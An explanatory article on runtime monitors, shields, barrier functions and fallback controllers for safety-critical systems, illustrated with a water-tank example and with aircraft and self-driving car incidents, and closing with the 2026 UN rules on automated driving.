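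Delay suits rules about timing. *Timed Runtime Monitoring for Multiparty Conversations* (Neykova, Bocchi and Yoshida, 2014) gives the example of a program that searches log files on behalf of another program and must reply after exactly 20 seconds. If the reply comes early, the monitor holds it until the right moment. If the deadline passes without a reply, waiting longer cannot help, so the monitor raises a timeout error and the program can stop searching and carry on.

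Brat and Pai recommend choosing a response by weighing the consequences if it fails against the benefit if it succeeds. They add that a higher rate of false alarms may be tolerable when more is at stake, although this holds better for mild responses than for drastic ones.

### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only halt a program. His model, the security automaton, reads each step just before the program takes it. If the automaton has a next state for that step, the program continues. Otherwise, the monitor terminates it. One of his examples is the rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The automaton for this rule has two states, "no file read" and "file read". The second has no next state for sending, so if the program tries to send a message after reading a file,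 the monitor halts it before the message leaves.

Schneider proved that monitors that work by halting the program can enforce only safety rules, and not even all of those. Halting does not enforce a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds, because time keeps passing. It does enforce a limit counted in program steps, although it hardly helps the person who is waiting. Another of his examples is a rule that a seller, once paid, may do nothing except deliver the service. If the seller's program halts right after the payment, it has obeyed the rule, but the customer gets nothing.

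Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, separate the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least 3 time units.
- A delivery must follow every request within 3 time units.

A monitor can enforce the first rule because it can refuse a login, though it cannot prevent a failure or a clock tick. A clock tick completes a violation of the second rule, and halting the program does not prevent that tick. A designer can test each rule by asking which event would complete a violation. If that event is the passing of time, the monitor must be able to take action itself before the deadline.

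*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can do more than halt a program. A truncation automaton can only halt the program, like Schneider's monitors. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, and an insertion automaton can add actions of its own. An edit automaton can do all of these. Suppose a shop requires shipments and payments to come in pairs, in either order, and the program tries to ship first. A monitor that can only halt the program must either allow the shipment, and risk that no payment follows, or stop a sale that may be legitimate. An edit automaton can hold back the shipment and insert it once the payment arrives.

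Ligatti and colleagues judge an enforcer by two requirements:

- *Soundness*: everything the enforcer lets out obeys the rule.
- *Transparency*: if the program already obeys the rule, the enforcer leaves the meaning of its behaviour unchanged.

The second requirement matters because an enforcer that blocks everything is sound for most rules but useless. Ligatti and colleagues define a strict and a looser form of this requirement. In the strict form, the enforcer must let each action of a compliant program through before it examines the next one. This suits interactive programs, where the next action may depend on the result of the last. The looser form allows changes that make no difference, such as closing a file once instead of twice. Holding back the shipment fails the strict form but can meet the looser one.

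Even an enforcer that can edit a system's actions cannot insert one that needs a password it does not have. In a real-time system, it may also fail to finish its computation before the action is due.

### Shields and the water tank

A shield permits only actions that leave a safe way to continue, and a program computes it in advance from the rule and a model of the environment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, apply shields to agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. They illustrate the idea with a hot-water tank, of which this is a smaller version:

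- The tank holds 10 units and must always contain at least 1.
- While the valve is open, 1 or 2 units flow in at each step. While it is closed, none do.
- At each step, 0 or 1 unit flows out.
- After the valve switches, it must stay in its new position for three steps, to limit wear.

Suppose the valve is closed, the tank is half full at level 5, and the controller opens the valve. In the worst case the level rises to 7, then 9, then 11, and the tank overflows. An ordinary monitor would report the violation at the third step. At the second step no rule is broken, but the valve cannot close, so the overflow is already unavoidable. The controller could have prevented it only by not opening the valve. At level 4 the worst case is exactly 10, so 4 is the highest level at which opening is safe.

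To find such limits automatically, a program treats the situation as a game. At each step the controller chooses the valve position, then the environment chooses the flows. The environment wins if the tank ever overflows or runs dry. The program starts with the states in which the controller has already lost and works backwards:

1. Any level above 10 is lost.
2. If the valve must stay open for one more step, levels 9 and 10 are lost too, because 2 more units would overflow the tank.
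3. If it must stay open for two more steps, levels 7 and 8 are also lost.
4. If it must stay open for three more steps, so are levels 5 and 6. Opening the valve commits the controller to three steps, so the shield forbids opening at level 5 or above.

The same method finds the levels at which closing the valve could empty the tank. The states that remain form the "winning region". From each of them, the controller has at least one choice that keeps it inside the region, whatever the environment does. The shield is a list of those choices:

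| Level | Valve closed and free to switch | Valve open and free to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Must open | Must stay open |
| 2–3 | Either | Must stay open |
| 4 | Either | Either |
| 5–8 | Must stay closed | Either |
| 9–10 | Must stay closed | Must close |

Alshiekh and colleagues' tank holds 100 litres, and their shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. They solve the game, which has 602 states, before operation starts, so at runtime the shield only has to look up the current state.

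A shield is sound as long as the model is right, but it is not transparent in the strict sense. It forbids opening the valve at level 5, even though doing so usually causes no overflow, because the worst flows seldom come three times in a row. Alshiekh and colleagues prove a weaker property, minimum interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only if some behaviour that the model allows could then lead to a violation that no later choice would prevent.

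### Filtering choices or overwriting them

A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions (a pre-shield), or after, by replacing the choice only if it is unsafe (a post-shield). With the valve closed at level 5, a pre-shield removes "open" from the list, while a post-shield replaces "open" with "stay closed" if the agent chooses it.

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions and lets it pick the best one, so the agent's software must be able to accept such a list. A post-shield works with any controller, including one that its owner cannot change, but the action it substitutes may be a poor one, such as braking hard when a slight turn would have been enough. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank several actions so that the shield can choose the highest-ranked safe one.

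Overwriting also complicates learning, because the agent chooses one action and experiences the result of another. The designer can penalise the chosen action or credit it with the result of the replacement. If the designer credits it, the agent has no reason to stop choosing unsafe actions, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones. An agent trained with penalties may still choose some unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that in both cases the shield must stay in place after training.

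It also helps to have the shield in place while the controller is learning. In experiments by Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), reported in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, controllers that learned with a shield did better than controllers that received one only after learning. A controller that learns without a shield probably comes to depend on actions that the shield later blocks. Brorholt and colleagues call the two arrangements "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding", but these terms have other meanings too, so anyone comparing results has to check which meaning a paper uses.

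### When the model is wrong

The guarantee for the tank holds only for the flows in the model. If a faulty pump pushes in 3 units per step, opening the valve at level 4 can raise the level to 13. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the controller, so the proof does not cover what happens afterwards. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the field, adds that a shield cannot make up for a vision system that misclassifies an object.

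Engineers can at least monitor the model's assumptions. If the tank ever gains more than 2 units in a step, the assumption about the inflow is false, and the system can raise an alarm or switch to a more cautious shield. This helps only if the first unexpected inflow is too small to cause a failure.

Some enforcers adjust their model during operation. Könighofer and colleagues describe one that measures disturbances, such as wind, and restricts the system less when they are mild. If the disturbances suddenly grow, the system is unsafe until the enforcer has updated its model. Such an enforcer therefore needs a minimum level of restriction, based on the worst disturbance that engineers consider realistic.

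A more careful way to learn a shield is to test each change before using it. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) splits the data for each update in two, using one part to propose a larger set of safe states and the other to certify it. The new shield is used only if it passes this test. The test needs separate data because a shield would look better than it is on the data used to propose it.

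### When the shield is too cautious

The tank's shield assumes the worst flows at every step, which wastes capacity if they are rare. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced probabilistic shields, which allow an action if its risk stays below a chosen limit.

Suppose each flow in the tank takes either of its two values with equal chance, independently at every step. If the valve is opened at level 5, the tank overflows only if it gains 2 units three steps in a row, which has a 1 in 64 (1.6%) chance of happening. At level 6, the chance of overflow is 10.9%. A shield that allows at most a 2% chance of overflow would therefore let the valve open at level 5 but not at level 6. If high inflows tend to come together, as they would after heavy rain, both figures are too low.

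The 2025 review tested such limits on a simulated delivery drone that had to pass buildings in gusty wind. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest gap. With a limit of zero, it never took the gap and flew the long way round. With limits of 3% and 5%, it flew between the buildings but kept a little further from the walls. These two drones also learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded drone or the one with a limit of zero. Stricter limits led to fewer crashes during training, so the choice of limit depends on how serious a crash would be.

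The shield in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies its risk limit to each action separately and does not count risks that the agent has already taken and survived, so the total risk can exceed the limit. Under a 5% limit, an agent that took the full 5% risk at each of 20 steps would have a 64% chance of at least one accident. Operators who care about the risk of a whole mission have to measure it separately or use a much lower limit per step.

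Newer software makes shields easier to try. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool that computes the risk of every action in every state and connects the result to standard learning programs. In one test, an agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. With risk limits of 1% and 0.1%, it fell in only a few times during training. Without a shield, it learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling in, so a good task score was not evidence of safety. In another test, a moving opponent tried to catch the agent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and avoided the opponent throughout, while the unshielded agent never learned to escape.

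In both tests, the software generated the shield's model directly from the game, so the model was exact. A study of Atari video games by Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues also used an exact model, since its shield looked a limited number of steps ahead by running the game's emulator. The best existing agents broke most of the study's 42 safety rules, and the shield made them safer. These results are good evidence that shields work with an accurate model, but much weaker evidence about a real drone, because nobody has an exact model of the wind. Pranger and Könighofer's tool also handles only small numbers of states so far.

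### Old readings and late decisions

The tank's shield so far relies on a current reading of the level. If the reading is old, the shield has to allow for every level the tank could have reached since. Suppose the valve is open and the reading from one step ago is 7. The level could now be 7, 8 or 9. At 9, another step with the valve open could overflow the tank, so the shield must close the valve. With a current reading of 7 or 8, it could have left the valve open.

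| Age of the reading | Levels with a free choice, valve closed | Levels with a free choice, valve open |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 2–4 | 4–8 |
| One step | 3–4 | 4–6 |
| Two steps | 4 | 4 |
| Three steps | No shield can guarantee safety | No shield can guarantee safety |

With a delay of three steps, a reading of 3 while the valve is open means the level could be anywhere from 3 to 9. Leaving the valve open could overflow the tank if the level is 9, and closing it could empty the tank if the level is 3. Since neither action is sure to be safe, the engineers need a faster sensor, a larger tank or a valve that can switch more often. They should therefore establish the delay as part of the time budget, before they compute the shield.

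Delay is one case of a wider problem, in which the controller sees only part of the true state. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) build shields for such systems in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. An earlier version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, found that learning was safe only with the shield. Exact answers are hard and sometimes impossible to compute in this setting, so the usual solution is a shield that forbids all unsafe actions and some safe ones.

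The decision itself can also come too late. Könighofer and colleagues describe online shields, which save memory by analysing only the next few steps while the agent waits to act. This analysis has no guaranteed maximum duration, so they recommend online shields only where a pause does no harm.

de Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, offer a solution for systems that cannot pause. They use two enforcers for a drone inside a fence. The first checks each movement command and replaces an unsafe one. The second, a "temporal enforcer", reserves a small slice of processor time at the end of each cycle. If no checked command has appeared by then, it sends a simple safe one, in this case "hover".

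The researchers tested this on a small indoor drone, with a person using a game controller in place of the unpredictable software. Their first enforcer used a general-purpose logic solver, which sometimes took too long. Each time, the temporal enforcer intervened and kept the drone inside the fence. A command that arrives after the hover order is still a problem because it is based on old readings. De Niza and colleagues let each application decide whether to use or discard it. Discarding it is the safer default for a drone, since a new command will follow in the next cycle.

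### Control barrier functions

Listing every state works for a tank with ten levels but not for a vehicle whose position and speed vary continuously. A control barrier function replaces the list with a formula. Engineers choose a quantity *h* that is positive while the system is safe and zero at the edge of safety, and they permit only actions that satisfy:

```
rate of change of h ≥ −α × h        (α is a positive constant)
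```

Far from the edge, *h* is large and is allowed to fall quickly. The allowed rate of fall decreases as *h* shrinks, and reaches zero when *h* does. The system therefore never crosses the edge, provided that the model of its motion is right and it can always carry out a permitted action.

For a drone flying straight at its fence, *h* can be the distance *d* to the fence. This distance shrinks at the drone's speed *v*, so the condition becomes *v ≤ α × d*. With α at one third per second, the drone may fly at up to 15 metres per second when it is 45 metres away, and up to 5 metres per second when it is 15 metres away. If a learned controller commands 12 metres per second at 15 metres from the fence, the enforcer reduces this to 5. This is the "modify" response, which changes the command only as much as the condition requires.

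The constant α has to match how hard the drone can brake. A drone that follows the limit exactly slows down at *α × v*, which is 5 metres per second squared at 15 metres per second, the most that the drone in the earlier calculation could manage. A larger α would let it fly faster near the fence but would require harder braking than it is capable of. The drawback of the chosen value is that the drone starts slowing 45 metres from the fence, although full braking takes only 22.5 metres. Reaction delays require a further margin.

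Könighofer and colleagues describe a method that uses a simple class of barrier functions. These functions are easy to compute and give smooth control, but they have to be overly cautious to be safe. The method learns a better model of the system over time so it can relax the limits.

### Simplex and runtime assurance

Correcting single commands makes sense when the controller is otherwise worth keeping. When the controller itself may have failed, replacing it is better. The Simplex design does this with three parts: a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a rule for switching between them. The inverted pendulum described earlier, whose monitor switched to a safety controller, worked this way.

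The switching rule must let the complex controller continue only if the trusted controller could still keep the system safe after the complex controller's next action. For the drone with a braking fallback, the switching point is the alarm distance calculated earlier, 31 metres at 15 metres per second.

If a design switches at 31 metres whatever the speed, the complex controller can operate in 48% of the 200-metre square from that calculation. At 5 metres per second the alarm distance is only 5 metres, so a rule that takes speed into account leaves the controller 90% of the square. De Niza and colleagues mention a later version of Simplex that combines calculations made beforehand with reachability analysis, which works out the states a system could get into. A rule that describes more exactly what the fallback can do has to interrupt less often, but it takes more computation and more effort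 to verify.

Aviation engineers call the whole arrangement of monitor, switch and fallback "runtime assurance". Brat and Pai's recommendations for it are preliminary and do not have the force of regulation, but an assessor can use them as a checklist:

- The fallback must be safe from every state in which the monitor might call on it.
- It must work in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- Whatever disables the main function must not also disable the monitor or the fallback.
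- Switching must not make the system unstable.

The third point rules out a fallback that relies on the same camera as the controller it replaces. The fourth concerns the return to normal operation. If the complex controller takes over again as soon as the drone backs away from the line, it may fly the drone straight at the fence again, and the two controllers will keep alternating. One remedy is to return control only after the drone has moved some distance further inside the line and held still for a few seconds.

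The industry standard ASTM F3269-21 also requires that the fallback's output be ready when the fallback is selected, and that exactly one function control the output at any time. A fallback that needs two seconds to start would fail the first requirement, and those two seconds would count toward the time budget.

### Several fallbacks

Whether stopping is safe depends on where the system is and what still works, though many designs treat it as the safe default. Hovering keeps a drone inside its geofence only while it has battery power and a good position signal, and without the signal it drifts. Landing needs working motors and clear ground. A parachute needs enough height to open, and the wind may carry the drone outside the geofence. Cutting the motors requires almost nothing else to be working, but it makes the drone fall.

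Engineers can arrange several fallbacks in order and attach a condition to each. For example, a drone can hover if its position signal is good, land if the signal fails or the battery runs low, and open a parachute if the motors fail. Later fallbacks should depend on less equipment. A handover to a person also needs a fallback, because the person may not respond. If nobody takes control within, say, ten seconds, the drone lands by itself.

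At times, every available action may also exceed the risk limit. Pranger and Könighofer's tool then permits only the actions with the lowest risk. This is more sensible than refusing every action, since a moving vehicle would keep moving anyway. For the tank, it would mean choosing between a small chance of overflow and a large chance of running dry. These are different harms, but a single risk figure counts them equally, so the tank's owner has to decide beforehand which is worse.

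When a system has several monitors and fallbacks, their commands can conflict. For example, a geofence monitor may command a hover while a battery monitor commands a landing. Brat and Pai recommend checking that the monitors and fallbacks are consistent with each other and with the main system. In this example, landing should take priority, because a drone that hovers until its battery is empty will come down uncontrolled.

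## Reaction times in aircraft and cars

An automatic reaction can come too late, be wrong for the situation, or be triggered by false data. Aircraft and cars provide well-documented examples of each, because investigators can often use recorded data to reconstruct a crash to within a fraction of a second.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have passed out in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrated too long on a target. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. Its rule is that this escape path must always clear the ground. If that path is about to touch the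 terrain, the system flies the manoeuvre itself and then returns control to the pilot.

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked avoiding collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Auto GCAS therefore waits until a pilot who was still in control would almost certainly have acted. In trials, pilots generally did not object to a recovery that began within about 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment.

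A rough calculation shows how much height an aircraft can lose in those seconds. An F-16 diving at 300 metres per second, 50 degrees below the horizontal, loses 230 metres every second. If it pulls up at 5 g, or about 4 g after subtracting gravity, it follows a curve with a radius of about 2,300 metres and loses another 820 metres before it levels out. Starting the pull-up 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment leaves a margin of about 345 metres. An aircraft that is upside down must first roll upright, which can use up much of that margin, so the prediction has to include the roll.

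In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft went into a dive at more than 600 knots. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student to recover, but the student did not respond in time. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. By 2020, the Air Force had credited the system with saving at least seven F-16s. That count depends on investigators' judgement that the pilots would not have recovered without it, which is easy to accept when the pilot was unconscious. The task suits automation because the ground does not move and a short climb is rarely harmful.

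### Time-to-alert in satellite navigation

A satellite-navigation receiver can show a precise position that is wrong, for example because a satellite's clock has failed. Aviation receivers check for this by comparing signals from different satellites. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position. With a fifth, it can detect that one signal is inconsistent with the rest, and with a sixth, it can usually work out which one to ignore.

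In Annex 10 to its founding convention, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets two limits for each phase of flight. The alert limit is the largest position error allowed without a warning. The time-to-alert is the longest allowed delay between the error exceeding this limit and the warning. The last column of the table gives the distance an airliner covers in that time at a typical speed.

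| Phase of flight | Horizontal alert limit | Time-to-alert | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise over an ocean | 7.4 km | 5 minutes | 75 km at 250 m/s |
| Terminal area, near an airport | 1.85 km | 15 seconds | 1.8 km at 120 m/s |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | 10 seconds | 800 m at 80 m/s |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 6 seconds | 420 m at 70 m/s |

A time-to-alert of five minutes is acceptable over an ocean because controllers keep aircraft far apart and there are no obstacles. On a precision approach, the aircraft descends about 22 metres in six seconds, and the pilots may go down to 60 metres above the runway before they must be able to see it. The six seconds cover only sensing and detection. The pilots then need time to notice the warning, decide to abandon the landing and start climbing.

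Comparing signals from different satellites works because a single fault usually affects only one satellite. An attacker can defeat this check by transmitting false signals that agree with each other. A receiver needs a separate source of data, such as motion sensors on the aircraft, to detect such an attack.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's large engines made its nose rise too easily at high angles of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and if it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. When the reading was too high, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS tilted the tailplane for about ten seconds to push the nose down. If the pilots corrected this with the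 trim switches and the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

In October 2018, the sensor that MCAS relied on aboard Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The final report by Indonesia's accident investigators (2019) describes how MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the crew tried to counter it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, one sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off, while the other read about 15. MCAS responded to the false reading, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

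MCAS quickly did what its designers had specified, and a faster reaction would have pushed the nose down sooner. The design relied on the pilots as a fallback, and Boeing assumed they would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session, and that Boeing had found such a delay could be catastrophic.

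The FAA approved a revised design in November 2020. The new software compares the readings from both sensors and switches MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle rises too high, and its strength is limited so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column. With two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which reading is right. Switching MCAS off is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A function the aircraft needed in order to fly would require a third source.

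### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, or almost 20 metres per second, when its radar first detected her.

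| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects her, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The lidar, a laser scanner, detects her, and the software classifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
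| 1.2 | The software classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. The car was about 110 metres away at first detection, and braking at 7 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in 28 metres. The software spent most of the available time trying to classify her. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing.

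Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. If the car could no longer avoid a collision by then, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

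Removing the suppression alone would not have prevented the collision, because the car was only about 22 metres away when the suppression began. If the brakes had taken full effect at that moment, the car would have struck her at about 7 metres per second instead of 17, and she would have been much more likely to survive. Preventing the collision would have required an earlier response, such as slowing for an object in the road before identifying it.

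Two other protections were missing. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone for much of the trip. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

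### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then started to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

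According to a technical review that Cruise commissioned and published in January 2024, the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. After a side impact, it was supposed to move the car out of traffic, which is often sensible because a car standing in a live lane may cause another crash. Here the car was safe only if it stayed still. The cameras had captured the pedestrian's legs, but the software did not correctly classify or track them.

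The harm came from the manoeuvre that followed the emergency stop, so a faster response would not have helped. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars in November 2023 and changed it so that a car would stay still after certain collisions. A more general remedy is to keep the car still until either the software has positive evidence that the space around and under the car is clear or a person has checked.

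Cruise's first reports to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) left out the dragging. In 2024, the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty under a consent order with the agency.

### Why the remedies conflict

The crashes call for different remedies, and a remedy for one kind of failure can make another more likely.

| Case | Main failure | Remedy | Risk of the remedy |
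|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Reaction to false data | Compare independent sensors and limit the force of the response | The function may switch off when the aircraft needs it |
| Uber | Late reaction | Respond to an unidentified object, without a waiting period | More braking for harmless objects |
| Cruise | Wrong reaction | Stay still unless the surroundings are known to be clear | Stopped cars may block traffic or emergency vehicles |

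Uber's one-second suppression protected against false data but delayed the reaction. Boeing's design had the opposite weakness, since it acted forcefully on one unconfirmed reading. The best way to avoid both problems is to match the strength of the response to the strength of the evidence. A car can ease off the accelerator at the first sign of an object and brake hard once a second sensor confirms it. In Tempe, the radar and lidar detected something within half a second of each other, more than five seconds before impact.

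### A formula for safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-Driving Cars*, make the reaction time an explicit part of the driving rule. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), defines the smallest safe gap between a car and the one in front:

```
gap = v_r × ρ  +  a × ρ² / 2  +  (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min)
      − v_f² / (2 × b_max)
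```

Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at its maximum rate, *b_max*, while the rear car accelerates at rate *a* for the whole response time and then brakes at only *b_min*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third term is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. When the actual gap falls below the safe gap, the rear car has to start braking within the response time.

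Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second. The rear car can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and will brake at 5 or more, and the front car can brake at up to 8. With a response time of half a second, the gap is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres.

| Response time | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 18 m |
| 0.5 s | 29 m |
| 1 s | 44 m |
| 2 s | 77 m |
| 3.75 s | 140 m |

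The required gap grows faster than the response time, because the rear car gains speed before it brakes and then needs more distance to stop. A car with a slow monitor can still obey the rule by keeping a larger gap, but in city traffic other drivers would keep moving into a gap of 140 metres.

The guarantee depends on the assumed limits. If the front car hits a stationary lorry, it stops much faster than 8 metres per second squared, and the calculated gap may be too small. On a wet road, the rear car may not be able to brake at 5 metres per second squared. The formula also needs the true distance and speeds, so it does not protect against false sensor data.

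### Can monitors keep up with driving models?

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that turns camera images and text into movements. One such model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, produces a short explanation for each plan, such as "change lane left because the traffic ahead is slow", and a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The car requests a new plan ten times a second. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested whether a monitor could use the explanation as a specification and check that the path follows it.

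The explanation must first be correct. In 150 examples from a driving simulator, a third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they referred to something that was not there, such as a car ahead when the car was in the next lane. Explanations were reliable much more often for routine driving than for lane changes, where only 16 of 42 were reliable. Among the 100 reliable explanations, 26 came with a path that did not match the explanation. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

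The simplest monitor translated the explanation and the path into standard labels, using a list of 200 phrases, and compared them. The others used an AI model to judge whether the two matched. These judges often made mistakes on bends when given only the path's coordinates. In one example, the explanation was "nudge left", but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right because the road curved right. The car had moved left relative to its lane, as planned. Adding the lane's position improved the results for all four judges.

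The table shows F1 scores, the measure used in the TRAC study, for the simple monitor and the four judges with lane information. A monitor has to finish each check within 0.1 seconds to check every plan one after another.

| Monitor | F1 score | Typical time | Time exceeded in 5% of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard labels | 0.38 | 0.002 s | 0.003 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.65 | 0.10 s | 0.16 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.71 | 30.5 s | 45.6 s |
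| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.78 | 3.75 s | 12.3 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.82 | Not measured | Not measured |

Jev 1.14 returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Its typical time is just over the limit, not counting the time needed to prepare the lane information. DeepSeek's model could check about one plan in 38, and at 20 metres per second the car would travel 75 metres before the verdict arrived. Qwen's verdict would arrive long after the 6.4-second path had ended.

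Yu and colleagues suggest that a monitor may not need to check every plan, because consecutive plans overlap. That would reduce the number of checks but not the delay of each one. Running 38 copies of the slower judge in parallel would produce a verdict on every plan, but each verdict would still come almost four seconds late.

False alarms are also a problem. The most accurate monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. In a test with Qwen's model, requiring two mismatches in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches found from 88% to 60%. A stricter scoring threshold had a similar effect, which would suit a disruptive response such as switching to a fallback. With a looser threshold, the monitor found almost every mismatch, but at least half of its alarms were wrong, so this setting would suit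 only a minor response such as logging.

The researchers tested the monitors on recordings that contained few unsafe paths, so the results do not show whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer. For now, a fast distance check like RSS is a better trigger for emergency braking. Comparing the explanation with the path could help with slower decisions, such as whether to reduce speed or hand over control.

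### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. There are two versions because the rules fall under two international agreements. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group that includes the United States, Canada and China, and it takes legal effect only when a country writes it into its own law.

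Regulation No. 185 will be adopted and enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of countries object. The formal notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives them six months to do so. Press reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date about a month after the vote, while an official quoted in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) expected January 2027. The other version does not become binding on a common date. After the vote establishes it, each country starts its own process and may decide not to adopt it, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

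#### Leaving the operating conditions and falling back

The manufacturer has to define the system's operational design domain and show that the car drives safely within it. The car must also deal safely with the boundaries of that domain. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, notes in its comments on an early draft that this includes moving to a low-risk state where necessary. For example, a car designed only for clear weather cannot carry on as normal if fog closes in.

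*The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes two types of automated driving system. The first relies on a user who can take over on request. The car must check that this person is ready before it hands over control, and if nobody responds, it must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state. The second type must operate without such a user. The readiness check addresses a weakness seen in Tempe, where the design depended on an operator who was not watching the road. In the Cruise crash, pulling over was the dangerous part, which shows why reaching the safe state needs its own checks.

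The rules leave much of the timing to the manufacturer. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as the centre of the approach. A manufacturer therefore has to calculate how quickly its car must react and defend the figure.

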